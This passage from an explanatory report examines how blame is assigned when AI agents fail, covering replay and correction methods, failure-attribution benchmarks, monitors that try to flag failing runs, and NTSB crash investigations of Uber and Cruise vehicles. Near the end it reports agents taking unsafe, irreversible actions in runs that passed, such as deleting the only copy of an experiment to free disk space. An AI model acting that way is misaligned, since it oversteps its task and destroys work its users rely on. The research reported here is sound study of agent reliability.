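The result is still awkward for Shah, who used the refund example to argue that we shouldn't blame a step for carrying out an earlier decision. The rule selects the tool call only because the call has a 10% chance of not following the retrieval. If it always followed the retrieval, redrawing the call would change nothing, and the point of commitment would move back to the retrieval. A little randomness in a late step is therefore enough to shift the blame to that step.

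The hospital case could easily produce the same split. Suppose the January agent records an allergy correctly 98% of the time, and the second model proposes penicillin for four in five similar patients with no recorded allergy. Redrawing the January entry would save the patient nearly every time, but redrawing the September proposal would do so only one time in five. The entry has the larger effect, but the proposal is the point of commitment among the steps that software carried out. The hospital's two suppliers could each commission a competent analysis and use it to blame the other, so whoever commissions one should specify the question in advance.

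### Redrawing a step or correcting it

Redrawing has the same weakness as the responsibility shares in the previous section. An agent that always makes the mistake looks blameless, because redrawing its entry produces the same error and so an effect of 0. Mahale describes such a zero as the absence of a measurement and recommends checking how often a redrawn step changed.

The alternative is to replace the action with a correct one. This is closer to the but-for test, and it works even if the agent would never have made the correction itself. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to propose three small corrections for each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. They found successful corrections for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, they re-ran the corrected version only for the programming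 tasks. For the mathematics, web search and medical browsing tasks, a model predicted how the corrected run would have ended, so those results depend partly on the accuracy of its predictions.

A yes-or-no score based on a single success is also vulnerable to luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They built a simulated online shop and collected 62 runs in which agents had failed at tasks such as refunding late deliveries. For each proposed correction, they restored the shop, made the change and let the same agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate:

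causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

The placebo runs, which restarted from randomly chosen steps with the original action unchanged, succeeded 27.7% of the time. If a method credits a correction when at least one of three attempts succeeds, and the agent recovers by itself at that rate, useless corrections would appear to work about 62% of the time.

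One run in the study had failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Most of the proposed corrections replaced that email. Seven of them succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Another proposal changed the refund amount just before the email. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund. Without the placebo, which re-ran the original step, that proposal would have looked useless rather than harmful.

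Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a re-run that succeeded without repairing the original failure. A team of agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the web pages it opened did not contain the data. When the researchers restarted the task from the beginning, the team gave the accepted answer of 30%, but said it had relied on general weather patterns. Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. The researchers re-ran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

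A correction that reliably works may not identify the original error. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the document at step 5 would fix the run, but so would entering the right amount at step 40. In the hospital, making an agent ask about allergies in August could save the patient, although nothing went wrong in August. Canale and Soulis therefore treat their score as a measure of effective repair, not of root cause.

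Correcting a step also requires a judgement about what the agent should have done. That is straightforward for an allergy letter that says "penicillin". It is harder for the September proposal, where the right action could have been to propose a different antibiotic, ask the patient a question or search older records, and each might have a different success rate.

### What replay cannot restore

The same request to the same model can produce different answers, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

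The cause was how busy the server was. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which of two tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the rewrite increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. A replay may still differ on another type of chip or a newer version of the software. An investigator should therefore first replay a run with no changes, and distrust any effect smaller than the variation this produces.

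Keeping the same randomness is also harder in a language model than in a chain of coin tosses. A common way to choose a token is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per token and pick the token whose interval contains a random number. A small change in one token's probability shifts all the later intervals, so the same number can pick a different token. Mahale simulated lists of probabilities that differed by 18%. With 100,000 tokens, the same number picked the same token as little as 0.4% of the time. The best possible method picked the same token 82% of the time, but it requires running the model an extra time at each step.

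Outside services can also change between runs. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failures from three multi-agent systems, feeding the agents the recorded responses up to the step in question and then letting them continue live. This reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% when the agents restarted from the beginning. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because it had received too many requests. On real coding tasks, Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 recorded runs.

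In the hospital case, replay would also require someone to have kept the January model and its inputs. Mahale sets out what a company would have to record for such a replay.

A replay that actually issues refunds, sends emails or orders drugs would cause new harm, so Shah uses imitation tools, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop. A hospital could give the January agent a copy of its database, but it can't re-run the nurse's decision, so from the sign-off onwards the replay would be partly a prediction.

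The amount of computation required is another constraint. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Shapley values require even more computation, because a run of only 20 steps has over a million possible groups of steps. Shah reduces the computation by sampling the orders in which steps are added, which makes the results less precise.

Finally, there is little evidence that these methods assign blame correctly in real systems. Shah and Mahale checked their scores on small simulated chains because they knew the right answer there. These checks show that the arithmetic works, but a real run may have dozens of steps and no known answer. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the measures monitoring tools already provide, such as how long each step took, pick out the steps that mattered, but it needed access to a live system making regulated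 decisions, which Mahale did not have.

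## Where AI agents' failures begin, and how well the step can be found

When a real agent fails after dozens of steps, nobody knows in advance which step was to blame. Researchers have looked for it by reading the record of the run and by restarting the agent partway through. The two methods rarely point to the same step, partly because both are imprecise and partly because the studies define an error in different ways.

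### When errors happen and when they show

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues at University College London reported on agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They collected runs by seven models from 2025, each paired with three kinds of agent software, on 89 tasks. Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed the automated tests used to judge success.

In each failed run, the researchers marked the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. A language model drafted these annotations. Two people then read the whole run independently, checked the evidence and settled the final labels. They agreed almost perfectly on the timing, although starting from the same draft may have increased their agreement.

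The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16. An investigator who starts from the first error message will therefore often start about ten steps after the decisive error.

The point of no return usually came soon after the decisive error, and in the median run it came one step later. (The medians for the two events, steps 7 and 12, are further apart because a median of gaps is not the same as a gap between medians.) About 39% of decisive errors left no time for repair, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error. The hospital had eight months to correct its false allergy entry, but only because nobody prescribed from it during that time. Its window was also short when counted in steps, with only a sign-off, a proposal and an injection.

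In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository, a folder that tracks changes to files. At step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to save the finished work and got an error message that it was not in a repository.

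The annotators put the point of no return at step 6, but their label reflects only what this agent did. Moving the finished pages into the right folder at step 23 might have been quite easy, and a different agent might have done it.

An error did not always make a run fail, either. Zhao and colleagues found at least one in 71% of the successful runs. Successful and failed runs differed in how agents responded to warning signs. Agents acted on at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed ones.

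The researchers also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. They gave a separate model the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked it whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, the model identified 18.2% of the runs that had passed it. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but most came after the point of no return. At best, it flagged 8.7% of failures before that point.

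Access to the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the catch rate from 3% to 22%. Similarly, a monitor in the hospital would need to see both the allergy letter and the form.

### Where the chance of success falls

In October 2026, Shen and colleagues tried to locate failures by measurement. They restarted an agent from many points in its own failed runs, which produced the prefix values and responsibility shares described earlier.

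The researchers' main agent used an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to fix reported bugs in real software. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each. Most tasks were unsuitable because the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so the researchers used failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. They continued these 47 runs 15,576 times in total, starting with eight continuations at roughly every fifth step and adding more wherever the success rate fell sharply.

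They also used continuations to certify a point of no return. This is the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was, and remained, no higher than 0.15. If none of n continuations succeeds, their formula for the upper limit on that chance is:

upper limit = 2.71 / (n + 2.71)

Eight failures out of eight give a limit of 0.25, which is too high for the step to qualify. The limit drops to 0.10 with 24 failures out of 24, which is low enough, but a single success among the 24 raises it to 0.19 and disqualifies the step. All 47 runs had a certified point.

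This is better evidence than an annotator's judgement because the agent had repeated chances to recover. But it applies only to that agent, with the steps it had left. Each run was limited to 100 steps, and 31% of the continuations failed by reaching that limit. In ten of the runs, the researchers gave the agent a fresh 100 steps from each point, and the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in only six of them.

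The largest-drop step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. The agent was usually reading something at that step, although reading also made up three-quarters of all its steps. In one run, the agent was investigating a fault in a plotting library. After step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent wrongly decided that the fault must lie in a different part of the code and searched for that part. The search itself did no harm, but with the agent settled on the wrong explanation, none of the 32 continuations after that step succeeded.

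Many failures had no such cliff edge. Shen and colleagues measured how concentrated the loss was:

concentration = largest fall / sum of all the falls

They called a failure sudden if the largest share was at least 50% and gradual otherwise. Seventeen failures were sudden and 30 were gradual. A smaller model gave a similar split, with 20 sudden and 40 gradual. The invented hospital case is also gradual, because its largest share, for the false entry, was 37%.

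### Comparing the measurements with a reader's judgement

Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and name the first mistake. The models named a step in 162 cases and found no mistake in the other 26. They picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of the 162 cases. They picked an earlier step in 67, a later step up to and including the point of no return in 45, and a step after that point in 43.

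This poor match was partly due to error in the measurement itself. When the researchers simulated their procedure on runs with known curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with the measurement.

Direct tests of the labelled steps are more convincing. The researchers measured the success rate just before and just after 95 of these steps, and at 64 of them it did not fall. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, they could have missed small falls but would probably have noticed most large ones. A human annotator who labelled 30 of the failed runs did only slightly better than the models, with 2 out of 23 labels at the step where the success rate dropped most.

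A developer might care less about the exact step than about when to start again. The researchers defined a restart point as the first step at which a fresh attempt, using only the remaining steps, had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than carrying on. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge labelled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the two newest judges found mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded, and so would have discarded good work.

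This comparison favours the measured restart point, because it assumes that a measurement would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. The researchers had measured only failed runs, so they couldn't check this assumption. They did run 240 real restarts from the measured points, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on.

### From 14% to about 50%

Restarting an agent hundreds of times is expensive, and often impossible. Most research therefore tries to find the error from the transcript alone.

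Much of this work builds on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Of these, 126 are short runs by teams that an algorithm assembled, and 58 are mostly much longer runs by a hand-built system. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

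Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the same steps. The best method showed the model one step at a time and asked whether that step contained a mistake. This found the labelled step 14.2% of the time, averaged across the two kinds of run, while random guessing would have scored about 12%. When given the whole transcript, the model named the responsible agent more accurately (53.5%) but found the step less often than random guessing would. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

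Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found 43% to 52% of the labelled steps in short runs and 25% to 39% in long ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity can contain more information about a transcript than its answers show. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a small Qwen model found 47.6% of the labelled steps in short runs, compared with 12.7% when they asked the model directly, one step at a time. Some of this gain may have come from the classifier learning which kinds of step the annotators tended to label.

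Other methods trace how each step used the results of earlier ones. *FALAT* first works out how the task should have been solved, without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't bias the search. It then classifies the links between suspicious steps, such as whether a step introduces a new error, builds on an old one or corrects it. A language model then judges whether fixing each remaining candidate would have produced the right answer. The method found 46.0% of the steps where failures began in short runs and 29.1% in long ones. It did better than earlier specialised methods, but the best newer models now score higher when simply asked to find the step.

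*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a map of which steps used which information, then traces each suspected error back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five when the correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, so the method attributed the error to the comparison rather than the retrieval. Similarly, if a scanner produced a legible allergy letter and an agent misread it, the error would be attributed to the agent.

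This method found 52.7% of the labelled steps across all of Who&When. The best of seven alternatives using the same language model found 43.5%.

It scored far higher, 80.3%, on 300 text-based runs from a newer test called Who&When Pro. But the errors in that test were planted, which seems to make them much easier to find. When simply shown the whole transcript, the same language model found 69.7% of them, compared with 17.9% of the errors in the original test. The lower figures are probably a better guide to failures that arise naturally.

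Accuracy was lower still in another test of natural failures. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first mistake in runs from software engineering, general computer use and science. The best score among six leading models was 26.8% in software engineering, 32.3% in computer use and 63.2% in science, where runs averaged only ten steps. A much smaller model trained on the human labels outperformed the leading models.

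### Problems with the labels

All these accuracy scores depend on the human labels being right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives one reason to doubt that they are. In 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs, a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended its work. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs.

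Those agents may well have made mistakes before the crash. But a label that names only an agent and a step can't record that the surrounding software also failed. An investigator who relied on such labels in the hospital might blame the January agent for an entry that a faulty database connection had altered.

Another way to score a diagnosis is to try the repair. Canale and Soulis did this with their simulated online shop, asking 13 models to choose one step in each of 62 failed runs and supply a better action. They measured how much the new action raised the success rate compared with re-running the original one. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised it by 51.3 percentage points and the worst by 32.3, but the differences between models were too uncertain to establish a ranking. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

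Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it placed a failure at the same step as most of the other models did. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure but eighth at repairing failures.

A crude shortcut can also score well against the labels. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on the tests they examined. But the strategy worked poorly for repairs. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

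They also tested whether models that could explain a failure afterwards could have prevented it. In this version, a model monitored each run as it happened and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, such as issuing a refund. Nobody told it whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on the same 62 failures fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points. Three other models showed no clear difference, so the drop may not be a general pattern. Still, it is a reason not to assume that someone should have caught a mistake at the time because a reviewer can easily see it afterwards.

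### Three meanings of "error"

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. In their formal definition, they also correct the actions that follow, which makes it much easier for an early mistake to qualify. In 34 of 95 runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. Correcting only the first fault might not have rescued those runs.

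Zhang and colleagues' annotators imagined the corrections while reading the transcripts, rather than re-running the agents. Re-running is a stricter test because an agent can make later mistakes again.

Rahman and colleagues instead ask whether a step was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that moment. To count as an error, the step must also commit the agent to something, rather than just read information, and must take the task off course. They tell annotators to judge each step without hindsight, so an action that was sensible at the time is not an error, even if a different action would have saved the run.

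Shen and colleagues look for a fall in the agent's chance of success, which they can do without judging whether the agent behaved sensibly. Bad luck can cause such a fall. A mistake that the agent nearly always makes doesn't cause one, and a mistake that it would probably correct may not either.

These differences explain some of the mismatch in the October study. Shen and colleagues gave their judges Rahman and colleagues' instructions, which exclude steps that only read information. Yet 81% of the largest drops occurred at steps where the agent was reading. A judge could still have chosen one of those steps by objecting to the agent's reasoning, but the instructions steered it towards later steps, where the agent acted on its mistaken idea. The labels were a poor guide to when to restart, but they may still have been right about when the agent made a mistake.

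In 88 runs from Who&When, the origin of the failure, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines it, matched the labelled decisive step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the usual reason was that the agents' plan already contained a false assumption, which they acted on at the labelled step. A language model did this annotation and no human checked a sample, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

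Some failures don't fit any rule that picks a single step. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs, which is broadly consistent with the many gradual failures that Shen and colleagues measured.

The three main definitions give these answers in the hospital case, using the invented chances from earlier:

| Action | Wrong on the evidence then available? | Would correcting it have prevented the injury? | Fall in the chance of a safe outcome |
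|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's entry in January | Yes, because it had the source documents | Yes | 0.95 to 0.60 |
| The nurse's sign-off | Depends on whether the documents were within reach | Yes | 0.60 to 0.40 |
| The second model's proposal in September | Perhaps not, if it had no way to check further | Yes | 0.40 to 0.10 |

### Which meaning matters for blame

The first column is the most relevant to blame, because blame depends on what someone knew or should have known. The second is close to the but-for test. It helps establish causation, but it treats the September proposal the same way as the January entry. The third shows where the patient's prospects got worse, which is useful for deciding where to add a check, but it can't show whether anyone behaved badly.

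Being wrong on the available evidence is still not enough for blame, since the nurse may have had no time to open the allergy letter. The agent can't deserve blame, so its mistake only raises the question of what its developer and the hospital should have known. The case for blaming them would be much stronger if tests had shown that the agent often misread scanned letters than if this was its first such mistake.

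Zhao and colleagues concluded that in 57.9% of failed runs, the agent could have avoided the decisive error with information that was already available. It had forgotten a requirement, misread a result or acted on an assumption it never checked. In another 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, and most of the rest involved an outside obstacle. The first kind of error resembles carelessness in a person and might call for better checks. In the second kind, someone gave the agent a job it couldn't do, so an investigator should ask who decided it was ready.

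*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent mentioned it but carried on. This is a reason for a hospital to have an independent check that compares the entry with the source documents, since the agent that made the mistake can't be relied on to notice it.

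It also weakens a supplier's claim that an error was undetectable. But an investigator has to confirm that the evidence was available before the harm and that someone could reasonably have understood it then, because the allergy looks much more obvious in the file after a reaction to penicillin.

### What failed test runs leave out

The January run would not appear in most of these studies, because it looked like a success. Rahman and colleagues looked for harm in successful runs as well as failed ones. They identified 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task, and judged that 75% were irreversible. In one run that passed its test, an agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Two language models disagreed considerably about which actions were unsafe, so 65 is not a reliable measure of how common they are. Still, a study that collects only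 failed runs can miss serious damage.

Failed runs in these tests usually harm nobody. In the 95 runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, no action affected anything outside the test environment. The agents mostly answered a question wrongly or wrote a faulty program. The tests involved no patient who later relied on the agents' work and no nurse who could have corrected it.

The tests also last for a number of steps rather than for months, and nobody replaced the model halfway through and then asked which version was responsible. The decisive error may come a quarter of the way through a typical coding run, but we can't infer from that how long a false medical record will go unnoticed.

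The studies selected their runs in ways that were sensible for their experiments, but this also means the results can't be read as rates of failure in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that their agent sometimes completed, Canale and Soulis kept failures that happened repeatedly, and Zhao and colleagues left out runs that crashed or never finished.

Feedback from the environment may also greatly affect whether an agent recovers from a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, software engineering agents still completed 72% of their tasks, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. They attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that programmers' tools provide. Because the samples were small, they describe these comparisons as only directional. A hospital database will usually accept a false allergy entry without an error message,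 so the 72% figure would be a poor guide to how often staff correct such an entry.

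## How investigators trace self-driving car crashes back in time

A self-driving car keeps a detailed log of what it detected, predicted and did, so crash investigators often have far better evidence than a hospital would have about a false allergy entry. They still have to decide how far back to look. In its best-known self-driving case, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced a death to management decisions made months earlier, but named the last person who could have prevented it as the probable cause.

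### How the NTSB works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It has no power to regulate and can only make recommendations. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* contrasts it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose investigations can end in a recall. The NTSB usually publishes the initial facts within 30 days, and Koopman expects a full report to take 12 to 24 months.

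Investigators start by recovering data, which they try to get from more than one source. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, they obtained the self-driving system's logs and videos from Uber, which was testing the car, and checked the recorded speeds against data from the car's factory-fitted computers. The police obtained records from video-streaming companies. They also drove the same car towards an officer with a bicycle at night to find out how far away a driver could see her. Uber, the carmaker Volvo and Arizona's transport department were all parties to the investigation. This gave investigators access to the engineers who understood the system, but their employers had an interest in the result.

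The investigators then build a timeline, usually counting back from the impact, and rule out explanations such as fatigue or faulty brakes. Finally, the board's members vote on the findings. They name a *probable cause*, list any contributing factors and recommend changes.

These investigations don't decide who should pay. Federal rules describe them as fact-finding, with "no adverse parties", and the law bars the use of any part of a board report in a civil claim for damages. But the board's regulations allow litigants to use the separate factual reports its investigators write, so a court can see much of the evidence without the board's opinion on the cause.

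### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, in which lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

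| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the classification to vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
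| 2.6 | Changes to bicycle, again assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, in the SUV's path; holds back from braking | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
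| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. To predict an object's path, it used the object's previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. When it briefly classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would move along the road with the traffic. It had no typical goal for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

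At 1.2 seconds, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than the 7 m/s² (0.71 g) that Uber allowed the software to use. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in such emergencies the system was programmed to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the system would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard solely to make an impact less severe.

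Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her own phone was in her bag. But the tablet had logged no interaction for 19 minutes, and her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

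The SUV came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and Herzberg would then have been in a normal driver's field of view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

That deadline looks too early. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact, but the SUV would have taken longer to reach the point of impact while braking. At the board's figure for maximum braking, the SUV needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, and without braking it covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. An attentive driver therefore had almost a second longer to start braking than the board allowed, which strengthens the board's conclusion that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, too late to react and brake.

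### From seconds to months

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. But the cars' software was not designed to account for such pedestrians.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, also found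 that the system would have avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car had two operators, one to watch the road and the other to make notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change let it test more cars. The operator no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and might have objected to them watching television.

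Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions, to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks and to brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. In the replay terms used earlier, Uber changed the policy and kept the pedestrian's movements fixed. The result suggests that better software could have saved her, but it doesn't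 show which change mattered most. The engineers also knew about this crash when they wrote the new version.

### Was the operator the cause?

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019), the board adopted all of this without amendment.

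The but-for test does not explain why Vasquez comes first. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching, if Uber had left Volvo's braking system on, or if Uber had written software that could track a person crossing a road. One of Uber's decisions would be the better candidate under the convention of choosing the earliest decisive error.

The board's choice is defensible. Everybody involved knew the software was experimental and would make mistakes. The operator's job was to catch them, and Uber had trained Vasquez for at least three weeks and told her not to use a phone. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

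The board's evidence also supports the opposite view. The board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and described long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Uber was thus relying on a safeguard that was likely to fail, and it then halved the number of people doing this monitoring and seldom checked on those who remained. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, called the behavior of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem".

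Porter and colleagues require that a duty be achievable, which helps to separate two kinds of inattention. Nobody can concentrate perfectly on an uneventful road for hours, so Uber deserves most of the blame for the risk that its operators' minds would wander. But Vasquez could have avoided watching a television programme on her phone. Her choice doesn't reduce Uber's blame for failing to check, since the company had already caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule.

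Which failure the NTSB ranked first matters little for preventing another crash. The board made two recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber. Koopman thinks these recommendations matter more than who takes the blame, but he also reports that the board later rated both of NHTSA's responses unacceptable.

In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed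 probation.

Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The conviction therefore didn't require proof that Vasquez had caused the death, and no court weighed her conduct against Uber's. Even so, Vasquez, the nearest human operator, was the only person to receive a criminal sentence, an outcome critics call a "moral crumple zone".

### A second harm in San Francisco

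A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 raised a different problem, because it involved two separate harms. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which concentrated on what the company had told regulators, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Counting from the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian, Exponent's timeline includes these events:

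| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent traced the dragging to a misread collision:

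1. Just before impact, the pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision detector used. They could see only her raised leg.
2. The detector relied on poor tracking data and concluded that the robotaxi had hit something with its side.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision triggered a less cautious response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
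4. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it moved off to find a place to stop.

The Nissan driver was a but-for cause of everything that followed, including the dragging. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without that driver, but that this was "only part of the story". Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be staff giving a second dose of penicillin after the reaction had started. The January entry would still be a cause, but it would do little to excuse the second dose.

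Cruise intended the pull-over to protect people by getting a car out of traffic after a collision. The error was letting the car do this without confirming what it had hit. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the robotaxi should at least have needed a remote worker's permission, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

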